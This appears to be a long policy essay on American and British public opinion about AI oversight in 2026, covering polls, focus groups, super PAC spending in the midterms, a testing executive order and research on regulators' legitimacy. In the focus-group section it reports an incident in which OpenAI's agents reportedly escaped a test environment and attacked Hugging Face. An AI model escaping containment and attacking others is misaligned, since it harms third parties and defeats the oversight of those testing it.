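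General worry about AI has changed little since 2023. The Pew Research Center (2026) found in June 2026 that 52 per cent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, the same share as in the summer of 2023. The main rise came before that, from 38 per cent in December 2022, just after the release of ChatGPT. Three years of warnings and accusations apparently did not change the overall balance, though some people may have moved in each direction. Pew's question is about AI in daily life, so someone who is worried about chatbots in schools may count as concerned but have no view on frontier models.

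Worry about AI does not necessarily make it a political priority either. Jain (2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters from around the start of June in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*. Twenty-seven per cent thought it likely that AI would cause human extinction, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two most important issues. The headline is unfair to voters, who may care about AI and still put the cost of living first. Some may also have called extinction likely without having thought much about it before the poll.

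Low salience makes the large majorities in these polls less dependable. A legislator may reasonably ignore a preference that won't decide anyone's vote. Framing also has more effect on issues people consider unimportant, so a majority that has never faced a determined opposing campaign could be easier to shift than its size suggests.

### A real incident and the executives' warnings

In July and August 2026, the research company Engagious used dial tests to test arguments for AI safety rules on focus groups of conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel about what they are hearing, and then discuss it. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds with different scripts.

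The July script argued that people should worry about catastrophic risks because Musk, Altman and Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with an account of how OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Most participants had never heard of the attack, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that the story had a "sizable persuasive effect" and that future dangers no longer seemed like "implausible cases of fearmongering".

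The accusation of regulatory capture may explain the difference, since it gives listeners a reason to dismiss Amodei's warnings but not an attack that has already happened. The difference also resembles the history of tobacco control, in which documents damaged the industry more than campaigners' metaphors did.

Conservatives were also more willing to accept specific measures than "more regulation" as a general idea. For example, the scripts proposed that the Department of Energy test AI systems, and that companies report worrying incidents and be able to turn their AI off in a crisis. Participants in the July groups supported the proposed measures whether or not they were worried about catastrophe. Some liberals worried instead that companies would ignore the rules or the government would enforce them badly. One woman asked, "Who's regulating the regulators?"

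These findings are useful for writing a better message, but they are weak evidence of what would persuade the country. Focus groups are small, and Engagious didn't randomly assign participants to hear about the executives or the incident. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds. For the August version, it added an acknowledgment that the dangers sounded like science fiction, and replaced the complaint that AI was making people "dumber" with one that AI was "dehumanizing". News during those weeks could also have affected participants.

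Engagious also tested a script for the other side, which performed badly. It said AI would transform health, food production and the economy, but participants didn't believe many of its claims. Engagious describes the script as praising the technology, without accusing anyone of seeking power. The safety script may therefore have outperformed an unusually weak opposing script.

### The experiment that is missing

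No published experiment on AI oversight appears to have tested the capture, hoarding or freedom charge against an equally strong reply. The experiments on AI messages mostly compare good news about the technology with bad news. The paper that used mock news articles noted that few studies had tested positive and negative arguments about AI against each other, and called for more.

The joint poll on SB 1047 comes closest to testing the anti-control framing, because everyone read the accusation that the bill might concentrate power before they gave an opinion. But everyone also read the reply. Without a group that read neither and another that read only the accusation, nobody can tell whether the accusation had no effect, or whether it reduced support and the reply restored it. Supporters of the bill could ignore the accusation if it had no effect, but they would need to make sure people heard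 the reply if it had restored support.

A proper test would randomly assign people to at least four groups, who would read no message, the charge, the reply or both. Other people would first rate the messages, as Chong and Druckman's raters did, to make sure the charge and the reply were about equally convincing. The researchers would then ask separately about the rule and its enforcer, since someone persuaded that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators might still want AI models tested. They would also need to ask again some weeks later.

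If 65 per cent of people supported a testing rule without any message, an experiment would need about 2,300 people in each group to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting a 4-point fall. Testing a single charge would take more than 9,000 people in total. That would be expensive but feasible, since Battiston and colleagues' experiment had more than 2,600 people in each of its four groups.

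## Effects on elections, laws and officials

Even if such an experiment found that anti-control messages hardly change public opinion, the messages could still affect policy. Opponents of AI oversight can try to persuade voters to elect politicians who won't regulate AI. They can also influence officials directly, by giving them a reason not to act, or an excuse to hide a less respectable motive, such as fear of a rich opponent. The American midterm elections of November 2026 gave the AI industry its first big chance to influence who got elected.

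### The money on each side

A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, the largest pro-industry one, launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. *AI Industry Picks up Crypto's Big Money Playbook* (Moore, 2025) reports that it aimed to defeat candidates who favoured stricter regulation. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the biggest donors. The group wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) sums up its donors' beliefs as "regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China", which combines the charge of regulatory capture with the argument about the race with China.

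A rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit in the network, and Amodei personally gave the network $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic barred the use of its money for elections. Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, campaigned against politicians they considered too friendly to the AI industry.

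*A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026) attributes $170.5 million of the $250 million in technology money cited in headlines to cryptocurrency groups, which leaves about $79 million for AI. Gage reports a similar but lower figure of $72.3 million by 6 November, from the campaign finance tracker run by Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy. The two trackers may count different groups, and both figures predate the reports that committees had to file by 3 December.

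Most of this money came from supporters of stricter rules, who spent $44.4 million to the industry side's $27.9 million, according to Transformer's tracker. The industry's side had been ahead in mid-April, by $8.15 million to $3.56 million, so its opponents outspent it by about two to one over the rest of the campaign.

Leading the Future had claimed much larger resources. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). But it finished the campaign with just over $20 million in the bank. The tracker counts only direct spending on federal candidates, so pledges, overheads and other advertising may explain some of the gap. A large announced total can also frighten politicians whether or not the group spends it.

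### Advertisements that left out AI

A Leading the Future advertisement called Chris Gober, a Republican running for Congress in Texas, a "MAGA warrior" who "knows how to win a fight". It mentioned investing in technology to "defeat China" but did not mention AI. The Texas Tribune found that most advertisements from AI super PACs in Texas left AI out, and noted that polls showed most voters were sceptical of it. The groups that paid for the advertisements had names such as American Mission and Defending Our Values, which, like the names of the tobacco industry's committees in California, reveal little about who funds them. Federal filings show who funds the super PACs, but few voters will look them up.

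An advertisement that presents a candidate as a MAGA warrior and doesn't mention AI may help elect an opponent of AI rules, but it can't persuade voters that those rules are a power grab. The campaign was therefore a poor test of whether anti-control framing wins votes. The industry's strategists left AI out, which suggests they didn't expect the subject to help them.

*Three questions that will define AI's political power* (Curi, 2026) reported that Public First's advertisements also largely avoided AI, even though polls favoured its position. Unpopularity therefore can't explain the choice. More likely, few people choose a candidate because of AI, so both networks got more for their money by talking about other issues.

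### The primary that Alex Bores lost

The most expensive contest was the 23 June Democratic primary in New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan. One candidate, the state legislator Alex Bores, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) puts the total from all pro-safety groups at $19 million.

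Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39 per cent. Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million in support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. He also promised to pursue the same AI rules as Bores. He told the two AI companies behind the spending, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you". Leading the Future had defeated Bores but not his policy, and voters who disliked AI rules had little reason to prefer Lasher.

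Both networks then became more cautious. By late October only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races, according to Sledge. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What the November results say about AI

Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Graham lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network also lost the two other competitive races that Gage counts, in Montana and North Carolina.

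A super PAC can improve its record by backing candidates who would have won anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) showed this for Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency network, which advertised a success rate of about 92 per cent. Its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's wins in safe seats are equally uninformative about its influence.

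Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, listed data centres, AI and "tech oligarchs" among the election's biggest losers. But the Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats and won both houses of Congress, and most of the industry's candidates in close races were Republicans, so those candidates could have lost even if no voter had considered AI.

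The results for Public First's candidates are the best evidence that voters were not rewarding support for AI rules. The group backed people from both parties because it expected them to support stronger safeguards. The four Democrats whom Gage lists all won, while four of the five Republicans lost. The Republicans should have done better if supporting AI rules had won votes.

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together did campaign openly on AI, and everyone they targeted in the general election lost. The groups reported eleven victories between them, but both counted the defeat of Jon Husted, a Republican senator from Ohio, so ten politicians lost. Nine were Republicans, and the national swing against their party may explain their defeats. It can't explain the defeat of the tenth, Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat, but one race is too little evidence to conclude that the groups' campaigns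 changed results.

Polls give very different impressions of how much AI mattered to voters:

| Poll, 2026 | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *New York Times*/Siena, October | The most important issue in deciding your vote, in your own words | Under 0.5% named AI or data centres |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | The most important problem facing the country | 3% chose AI |
| NBC exit poll, November | How much AI and data centres affected your vote | 56% said they were a crucial or major factor |

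These results are compatible because a voter can name only one issue as the most important but can call many issues major, especially when the pollster brings them up. The exit poll also asked about AI and data centres together, so someone angry about an electricity bill could have called them a major factor without having any opinion on frontier models.

The clearest votes were also about data centres. In 40 of 41 local ballot measures across ten states, people voted to restrict them. Edgewater, Florida, put a ban in its city charter. Ballot measures are specific and carry no party labels, so these results are much better evidence of public opinion than the congressional races. But the measures concern buildings that use local land, power and water, so a person could vote for the Edgewater ban and still agree with Sacks that Anthropic wants to capture its regulators.

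Hashim (2026) concluded in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Most voters never heard the industry's message from its advertisements, so this conclusion fits the evidence better than the claim that they rejected that message.

AI probably still had some influence. Before the vote, *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) argued that AI fed into worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics by Democratic advertising spending, and Democratic candidates in more than 130 races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres. Many of these advertisements appealed to the same resentment of powerful people as Senator Hawley's statement about a rich elite.

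### How a minority can win

Even if most Americans want AI regulation, whether a politician loses votes by opposing it depends on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to people when they vote. A legislator has to consider how many people on each side would change their vote over a rule, which can be very different from how many hold each opinion.

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 65,000 support a testing rule, 20,000 oppose it and the rest have no view. If 1 per cent of the supporters and 5 per cent of the opponents would decide their vote on this issue, a legislator who backs the rule gains 650 votes and loses 1,000, a net loss of 350 even though most voters support the rule.

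Now suppose that an AI disaster makes people pay more attention, so that 4 per cent of supporters and 8 per cent of opponents vote on the issue. She gains 2,600 votes and loses 1,600, so backing the rule is worth 1,000 votes. Nobody in the district has changed their mind about it. In general, she gains from backing the rule if

s × p > o × q

where s and o are the numbers of supporters and opponents, and p and q are the shares of each who would vote on the issue. With these numbers, supporters need to be only about a third as likely as opponents to vote on it. Greater salience usually helps the majority, because the committed minority was already paying attention.

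Money can give a minority even more influence. A super PAC can punish a legislator for a vote on AI by attacking her over crime or taxes, without persuading anyone about AI. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly "about sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future's signal was that anyone who promotes AI rules without the industry's input will become a target. Bores's defeat may have frightened some state legislators, even though the rival who beat him agreed with him. But Public First's spending signaled that a legislator in trouble over AI rules could expect help.

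Nobody has measured how many politicians changed their positions because of either signal. Brian Roberts, a political scientist at the University of Texas, told the Texas Tribune that AI groups were mostly supporting candidates who already agreed with them. If he is right, the groups' money affects who sits in Congress more than it affects what members believe.

### Where officials get their arguments

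When few people care about a complicated issue, officials and organised interests tend to settle it between themselves. The political scientist William Gormley called this "board room politics". An argument can then succeed by convincing a few hundred people in government, whatever the public thinks.

In *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers* (2024), the political scientist Daniel Schiff examined whether Congress follows the public's lead on AI. He collected about 4.9 million tweets with the hashtag #AI, 1,477 tweets about AI by members of Congress and 5,773 *New York Times* articles, all from 2017 to 2019. He used keywords to identify three frames: innovation, ethics, and competition with other countries, chiefly China. He then estimated whether messages from one group rose in the same weeks as messages from another.

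| Frame | Average congressional tweets per week | Change when public tweets rose by one standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| All AI messages | 6.66 | +22.4% |
| Innovation | 2.28 | +20.2% |
| Ethics | 1.98 | +13.1% (could be chance) |
| Competition | 0.81 | +3.7% (could be chance) |

Congress had much less influence on the public, with a corresponding rise of only 2.4 per cent. A second model, of effects over the following weeks, gave a similar pattern. So members of Congress seemed to pay more attention to AI when the public did, but not specifically to its ethical risks or to the race with China.

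Yet competition grew from almost none of Congress's AI tweets to about a quarter, and ethics from almost none to about half. Members apparently took these arguments from somewhere else, and Schiff suggests they may rely on experts for military and geopolitical questions. This supports the idea that the China argument can spread among officials without public demand for it.

This evidence is limited. Congress posted fewer than one tweet a week about competition, so Schiff's method could easily have missed a real effect. The public and Congress may have been reacting to the same events, and people who use the hashtag #AI aren't typical voters. Tweets also show what members talk about, which may differ from how they vote. The study ended three years before ChatGPT and didn't examine the capture, hoarding or freedom charges.

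*Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting* describes an experiment in which researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 state legislative offices. Messages about ethical harm engaged legislators in both parties as much as messages about economic competitiveness did, according to a summary published by LSE (2024). This suggests that supporters of oversight can get legislators' attention too, although reading an email doesn't commit a legislator to anything.

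### The attempts to override state laws

Support from powerful officials isn't always enough to pass federal preemption of state AI laws. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing those laws in a large budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz promoted a version in the Senate, but in July senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it. Republican governors were among those who had objected. They saw the ban as illegitimate control by Washington that would take away their states' right to govern themselves.

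The White House kept trying to override state AI laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge them in court. An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself, so in a March 2026 framework the White House urged Congress to override state laws that "impose undue burdens" and to create a "minimally burdensome national standard", the Texas Tribune reported. Congress still hadn't done so by the November election.

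These failures had much to do with the need to pass a new law. Congress passes few laws, so blocking a change is easier than making one, especially when voters give the issue little weight. This makes it harder to impose new federal rules on AI companies, but it also makes it harder for the companies to get Congress to override state rules they dislike.

Preemption therefore had a better chance of passing as part of a bargain. The FRONTIER Act and the Senate's draft bill both combine federal powers over dangerous models with limits on state laws. A member of Congress who would never vote just to cancel California's rules might accept that exchange. The "patchwork" argument could then partly succeed, because members could support preemption and truthfully say they had voted for AI oversight.

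### The testing order

The argument about China had a more visible effect in the spring of 2026, on a decision Trump could make alone. He was due to sign an executive order on the cybersecurity risks of new models such as Mythos, including a programme for testing them before release, but cancelled the ceremony hours beforehand. He told reporters "We're leading China" and said he didn't want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead".

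About two weeks later, on 2 June, Trump signed a slimmer version. According to Sheehan (2026), in *Trump’s AI Order Won’t Stymie U.S. Competition with China*, it created a voluntary programme under which the government tests powerful models 30 days before their release, down from 90 in the earlier draft. The argument about China had delayed and weakened the order.

The argument about China isn't an anti-control frame, so this case shows only that an argument can change policy through an official without changing public opinion. Outsiders also can't tell whether Trump believed the argument about the lead over China, or gave in to advisers or companies and chose an explanation that sounded patriotic. Either way, it gave him an acceptable public reason for shortening the tests, even though most voters in polls supported mandatory tests.

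Sheehan thinks the argument is mistaken. Since 2023, Chinese developers have had to register public generative AI models and test them extensively before release. A model must give "correct" answers to at least 90 per cent of questions on sensitive subjects. Some companies waited months for approval and others gave up on generative AI, yet China's leading developers largely caught up with American ones over the same period. This is a stronger reply than citing China's labelling rules, because testing before release takes time.

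If Chinese developers could close most of the gap with the United States despite rules that made them wait several months, a voluntary 30-day programme is unlikely to cost the United States its lead. This doesn't prove that testing is harmless. Sheehan attributes China's progress mainly to talent, companies and engineering resources, and nobody knows how fast its developers would have moved without the rules.

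The same concern about foreign rivals can justify tighter control, such as the export controls on Mythos and Fable that followed ten days later.

### What changes as more people care

Before the election, a survey of more than 6,000 people by Blue Rose Research found that AI had risen in importance more than any other issue but still ranked only 29th out of 39. In the *New York Times*/Siena poll of battleground states, AI ranked above crime and gun policy, according to Hashim and colleagues. Few people name gun policy as their top issue either, yet it has enough committed voters to affect elections.

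The industry's losses may matter more to politicians than the public's exact priorities. White argues that much of the cryptocurrency groups' power in Congress came from members' fear of them, and that the groups' defeats have significantly reduced their dominance. Hashim expects the same for AI, and predicts that in the first months of 2027 Congress will pass a bill tougher than the FRONTIER Act, with mandatory testing, approval of the most powerful models and narrower preemption. His prediction requires only that legislators now think opposing the industry is safe, whether or not voters chose the Democrats because of AI.

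The bill could still fail, because Trump would have to sign it or enough Republicans would have to join the Democrats to override his veto. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, expect the Democrats to divide, because many kinds of Democrat won and they agree on little about AI. Voters will also want changes they can notice. A Congress that responds to them may start with electricity bills, jobs and data centres, and leave the testing of frontier models to the small group of officials and companies that already handles it.

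Greater salience would also give opponents of oversight a reason to argue their case publicly. In 2026 they could leave AI out of their advertisements because so few people voted on it. If a testing bill became a leading national issue, they could no longer avoid the subject and would have to explain why the government shouldn't have the power the bill grants. More voters would then hear the anti-control charges, but more of them would also have firm opinions, which are hard to change through framing.

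## What makes the public accept or reject an overseer

If a testing bill became a leading national issue, voters would have to judge who runs the tests as well as the tests themselves. Research on legitimacy suggests that they would look for fair procedure, democratic authorisation and good results. An overseer can have one of these without the others. For example, a panel of scientists may be fair but answer to nobody, while an elected minister may have a clear mandate but not know how to test a model.

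### Fair procedure

The psychologist Tom Tyler argues that people judge an authority largely by how it makes decisions and treats people, even when it rules against them. Tyler and Mentovich (2023), in *Mechanisms of Legal Effect*, describe what people look for:

- voice, the chance to put their case before the authority decides
- neutrality, which means applying open and consistent rules to the facts
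- respect for people's rights and dignity
- trustworthy motives, which people judge partly by whether the authority explains itself honestly

Accusations of regulatory capture cast doubt on regulators' neutrality and motives. A reader who believes Sacks's accusation against Anthropic will expect regulators to favour the company, even if they run their hearings politely.

In *The Role of Procedural Justice and Legitimacy in Shaping Public Support*, Sunshine and Tyler (2003) tested the theory on the New York police. In 2001 they mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of the city's registered voters and analysed 483 replies. In the summer of 2002, after the attacks of 11 September, interviewers telephoned 1,653 residents. Both surveys asked how fair police procedures were, how well the police fought crime, how evenly they served different groups and how likely offenders were to get caught.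 They then estimated how well each judgement predicted legitimacy with the others held constant.

Fair procedure was the strongest predictor of how legitimate people considered the police in both 2001 and 2002. In 2001, people who rated procedures one standard deviation fairer rated the police 0.62 standard deviations more legitimate, compared with 0.20 for performance and 0.11 for even service. In 2002, fair procedure scored 0.35 and even service 0.21, while the measure of performance hardly mattered. Legitimacy was the best predictor of whether people would give the police more discretion, which is the nearest equivalent to empowering an AI regulator.

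These surveys can't show what caused what, because people who already respect the police may assume that police procedures are fair. Only 22 per cent of recipients answered the mailed questionnaire. The questions also overlapped, since trust in the police counted towards legitimacy and trust in their motives counted towards fairness. Sunshine and Tyler acknowledged that the theory needed to be tested with experiments.

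Later experiments give it partial support. In *‘I can see that it’s bad for them’*, about 300 people saw police treat someone either fairly or unfairly. Those who saw fair treatment rated the police about half a standard deviation more legitimate. Participants were observers, as the public would be if it watched a regulator deal with AI companies.

Results from the field were more mixed. Weisburd, Telep and colleagues (2022), in *Reforming the police through procedural justice training*, randomly assigned some officers to intensive training in fair procedure. The trained officers treated people more respectfully and made fewer arrests, crime fell, and residents were less likely to see the police as harassing or violent. But residents did not rate the police as clearly more legitimate. This suggests that an overseer can improve its conduct without gaining much legitimacy, at least at first.

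In *Reconsidering the Role of Procedures for Decision Acceptance* (2019), Peter Esaiasson and colleagues found across a large number of experiments that fair procedures made people more willing to accept a decision, but that whether they liked the decision mattered far more. If they are right, most Americans would accept a testing rule simply because they want one. Fair procedure would matter mainly to the people who lose, such as a developer whose model fails the test or a business that relied on that model.

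The priorities may also differ between countries. *Perceptions of police legitimacy and its influencing factors* cites a Chinese study in which obeying the law contributed more to police legitimacy than fair procedure did.

People may give an authority little credit for being fair if they see it as belonging to another group. Tyler and Mentovich describe an experiment in which a researcher was rude to students at Berkeley. The students' self-esteem fell if the researcher wore a Berkeley sweater, but not if the sweater was from Stanford. Tyler and Mentovich infer that procedure matters less when the authority comes from outside the group. A conservative who thinks of AI evaluators as Californian progressives may therefore not be very reassured by how carefully they work.

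### Authorisation and results

In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished two ways to justify political authority. Input legitimacy comes from doing what the people want, usually as expressed in elections, and output legitimacy comes from solving their problems. Scharpf was asking what makes authority rightful, but his distinction also helps describe what the public expects of an overseer.

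People can respond differently to the same rule depending on who authorised it. In *Institutions and Behavior* (2010), Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman had students play a game in which each could cooperate or cheat. Groups voted on whether to penalise cheating, and a computer sometimes overrode the vote at random. The penalty increased cooperation more when the group had chosen it than when the computer had imposed it.

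A law on AI testing would have the authorisation of elected lawmakers, which a company's own restrictions lack. Nobody elected Anthropic to decide who could use Mythos, so people could object even if it decided wisely. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a September poll in which voters from both parties agreed that the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide AI's future. The poll was for a new group that Alex Bores had launched, and few people would choose billionaires over the public.

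An AI overseer has a harder time showing results, because its greatest success would be a disaster that never happens. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness, though they estimated that a dollar of preparedness saved about $15 in later damage. An AI regulator could at least publish the dangerous faults it found that developers then fixed. It would need to let outsiders check them, since AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026) found that fewer than half of American adults trust information from government agencies.

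In a survey experiment in four countries, Lisa Dellmuth, Jan Aart Scholte and Jonas Tallberg found that an international organisation's procedures and performance both affected whether people saw it as legitimate (*Institutional Sources of Legitimacy for International Organisations*, 2019). So doing well on one doesn't make the other unnecessary.

The sources of legitimacy can also conflict. Experts look more neutral when they are protected from politicians, but voters then have less control over them. Giving an elected official the final say has the opposite effects.

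### Wanting rules and distrusting the government

People can support a rule while distrusting its enforcer. *What the UK public thinks about AI* reports the results of the UK Compass survey, which Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights ran in December 2025 with an effective sample of 2,774 adults. Eighty-five per cent said the country needed stronger laws to make AI safe, while 10 per cent preferred voluntary guidelines. But 80 per cent distrusted the government's ability to control AI, so at least 65 per cent held both views, wanting stronger laws and distrusting the government's ability to control AI.

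These views are compatible. Someone who distrusts the government may distrust AI companies more, and a law at least gives courts and regulators something to enforce. The survey also asked about the government's ability to control AI, and a person can think the government has the right to regulate AI but still expect it to do so badly.

Many people apparently suspect the government is too close to the industry. The same report cites a September 2025 poll by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, in which 84 per cent worried that the government would put the technology sector's needs ahead of the public's. A clinician in one focus group, who wants stricter rules, alleged regulatory capture, saying Labour's position on AI "was written by the tech industry that they're regulating".

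American surveys show a similar pattern:

- Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults thought it highly important for the government to keep AI under human control. Sixty-seven per cent disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI, and few thought either party had an advantage on the issue.
- Agsten and Bruine de Bruin (2026), in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI*, found that 76 per cent thought the government was doing too little to regulate AI. On data centres, 59 per cent distrusted the national government, and 71 per cent did not trust big technology companies at all.

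Distrust of this kind makes people more receptive to anti-control frames. An opponent of testing only needs to remind these voters who would do the testing, without having to persuade them that AI is safe or that testing is useless.

Partisanship makes it easier to turn people against an overseer. When the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 per cent of Democrats and 8 per cent of Republicans said yes. Yet most supporters of both parties wanted more regulation. An opponent can truthfully tell Republicans that the next Democratic president will inherit the power to suspend models, and tell Democrats that Trump already controls the Commerce Department.

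Distrust doesn't always help opponents of regulation, though. The UK report argues that anxious voters move to Reform, a right-wing populist party, if they have given up on the state, and to the Greens if they still have some faith in it. Its regional figures don't support this well. Reform gained 21 points in Scotland, where 51 per cent had no trust at all in the government on AI, but only 11 points in the East Midlands, where 64 per cent had none.

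Reform and Green voters did agree on one question. When asked to choose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth, 90 per cent of Green voters and 55 per cent of Reform voters chose reining in billionaires. Across all voters, about 64 per cent chose this and 27 per cent chose growth. The report concludes that campaigners should present AI regulation as a limit on billionaire power. But the question measured a preference between two aims, and the survey didn't test whether hearing about billionaires makes people more willing to support a particular AI rule. People who resent concentrated power can also turn against a regulator, particularly one that seems friendly with the companies.

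### The overseers people say they trust

People who distrust both the government and AI companies tend to prefer an overseer independent of both. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked Americans in October to pick the three entities they most trusted to regulate AI.

| Who should regulate AI | Share choosing it |
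|---|---|
| Independent experts outside government and industry | 48% |
| A new federal agency for AI, like the Food and Drug Administration | 33% |
| AI companies | 21% |
| An international organisation | 21% |
| None of those listed | 17% |

Independent experts came first, but just over half of respondents left them out even with three choices.

Support is higher when pollsters ask about creating a new agency. MediaPost's *Poll: Most US Voters Want Strong AI Regulation* (2026) reports a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll in which 74 per cent of voters wanted a bipartisan government agency to regulate AI. The word "bipartisan" probably helped, because it led voters in each party to expect that the other wouldn't control the agency. Whether an agency stays bipartisan depends on the law behind it. The Federal Trade Commission was also designed to have members from both parties, but Trump dismissed its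 two Democrats in March 2025.

The word "independent" seems to have a similar appeal. *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. In the UK survey, independent regulators had the highest net favourability of any institution, at +26. The government's AI Security Institute scored −8, but 54 per cent had no opinion of it.

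An unnamed independent expert is easy to trust because nobody has attacked that person yet. No participant in any of the five UK focus groups could name an individual they trusted on AI. Real evaluators have employers, funders and political opinions that critics can question, as Sacks and the Foundation for Freedom Online did when they challenged METR's independence. Poll support for independent oversight may therefore fall once a law names the overseer.

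The UK researchers also played people a message calling for an independent regulator, which listeners rated continuously from 0 to 100. When the message reached the regulator's legal powers to test, audit and switch off unsafe systems, ratings rose by 11 to 18 points within 12 seconds in all six groups into which the researchers had divided the public. One group, the Alarmed Populists, later gave the message 79, though only 3 per cent of them trusted the government on AI. Listeners heard no opposing argument, so the test shows that the proposal is attractive, but not that its appeal would survive an attack on the regulator.

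### What better communication can do

Supporters of oversight could start by telling people who is paying for the messages they hear. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias* (1994), Arthur Lupia used an exit poll of 339 voters in Los Angeles County who had faced five complicated ballot measures on insurance. Voters who understood little about the measures but knew what the insurance industry wanted voted much like the best-informed voters. In *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (2015), Travis Ridout, Michael Franz and Erika Franklin Fowler found that attack advertisements from unknown groups worked better than a candidate's own, and that naming the donors could remove this advantage.

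Disclosing who funded the 2026 advertisements from groups with names such as American Mission would probably have weakened them, much as exposure campaigns damaged tobacco firms. But a safety message might also lose support once people learned that Anthropic had helped to pay for it, since 74 per cent of respondents in the Quinnipiac poll had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Honesty justifies that loss. Disclosure tells people whose interests to consider, though they still have to judge the argument.

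Another method, inoculation, warns people that someone may try to mislead them, then shows them a weak version of the misleading argument with a refutation. The psychologist William McGuire developed it in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. In *Neutralizing Misinformation Through Inoculation* (2017), John Cook, Stephan Lewandowsky and Ullrich Ecker explained to some participants how the tobacco industry had used fake experts. An article they read later, which used the same tactic to cast doubt on climate science, had much less effect on them.

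The effects are smaller outside the laboratory. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022) ran short inoculation videos as YouTube advertisements and found that they improved people's ability to recognise manipulation techniques by about 5 percentage points. Recognising a technique is also different from judging whether a claim is true. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games in 2023 and found that the games mostly made players more suspicious of all news, true or false.

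This is a particular danger with anti-control charges because some of them are true. A campaign that taught people to dismiss every accusation of regulatory capture would help any company that really was capturing its regulator. Warning people about a recognisable trick, such as attacking a rule without saying what it requires, would be safer. Opponents can also use inoculation, and Sacks's post about fear-mongering worked in a similar way against Anthropic's later warnings.

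Supporters of an overseer don't always have to discredit the arguments against it, because people can find those arguments convincing and still back it. In a University of Maryland survey about banning autonomous weapons, between 60 and 64 per cent found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that it could give an advantage to enemies who used such weapons. After also hearing the arguments in favour, 74 per cent supported a treaty and an international agency to enforce it. The opposing arguments that the university describes were about consequences, so the survey doesn't show whether support would have survived an accusation that the agency was corrupt.

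Supporters could also present oversight as a protection for freedom. In the UK survey, 57 per cent worried about AI's effect on personal freedom, so opponents of regulation aren't the only ones who can appeal to that concern. In Krishnamurthy and Hu's experiment, a freedom message also made doubtful Americans more willing to choose a hypothetical vaccine, though that vaccine was voluntary. Nobody appears to have tested such a message for AI rules. The message would be accurate for a law that stops companies or officials from using AI to watch people, but misleading for a rule that makes every user prove their identity. The British public seems to notice the difference, since 51 per cent opposed a national digital ID and 35 per cent supported easier online identification.

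### What only better conduct can do

Communication can correct a false belief about an overseer, but if the belief is true, the overseer has to change. For example, a better explanation of Fable 5's hidden limit would not have satisfied critics who objected to the secrecy.

Several changes to an overseer could address the charge that its power is illegitimate. A narrow scope limits what officials can do, and giving notice lets people know that a restriction exists and why. An appeal gives them a chance to be heard, independent review checks whether the overseer is neutral, and an expiry date means elected politicians must authorise the power again for it to continue.

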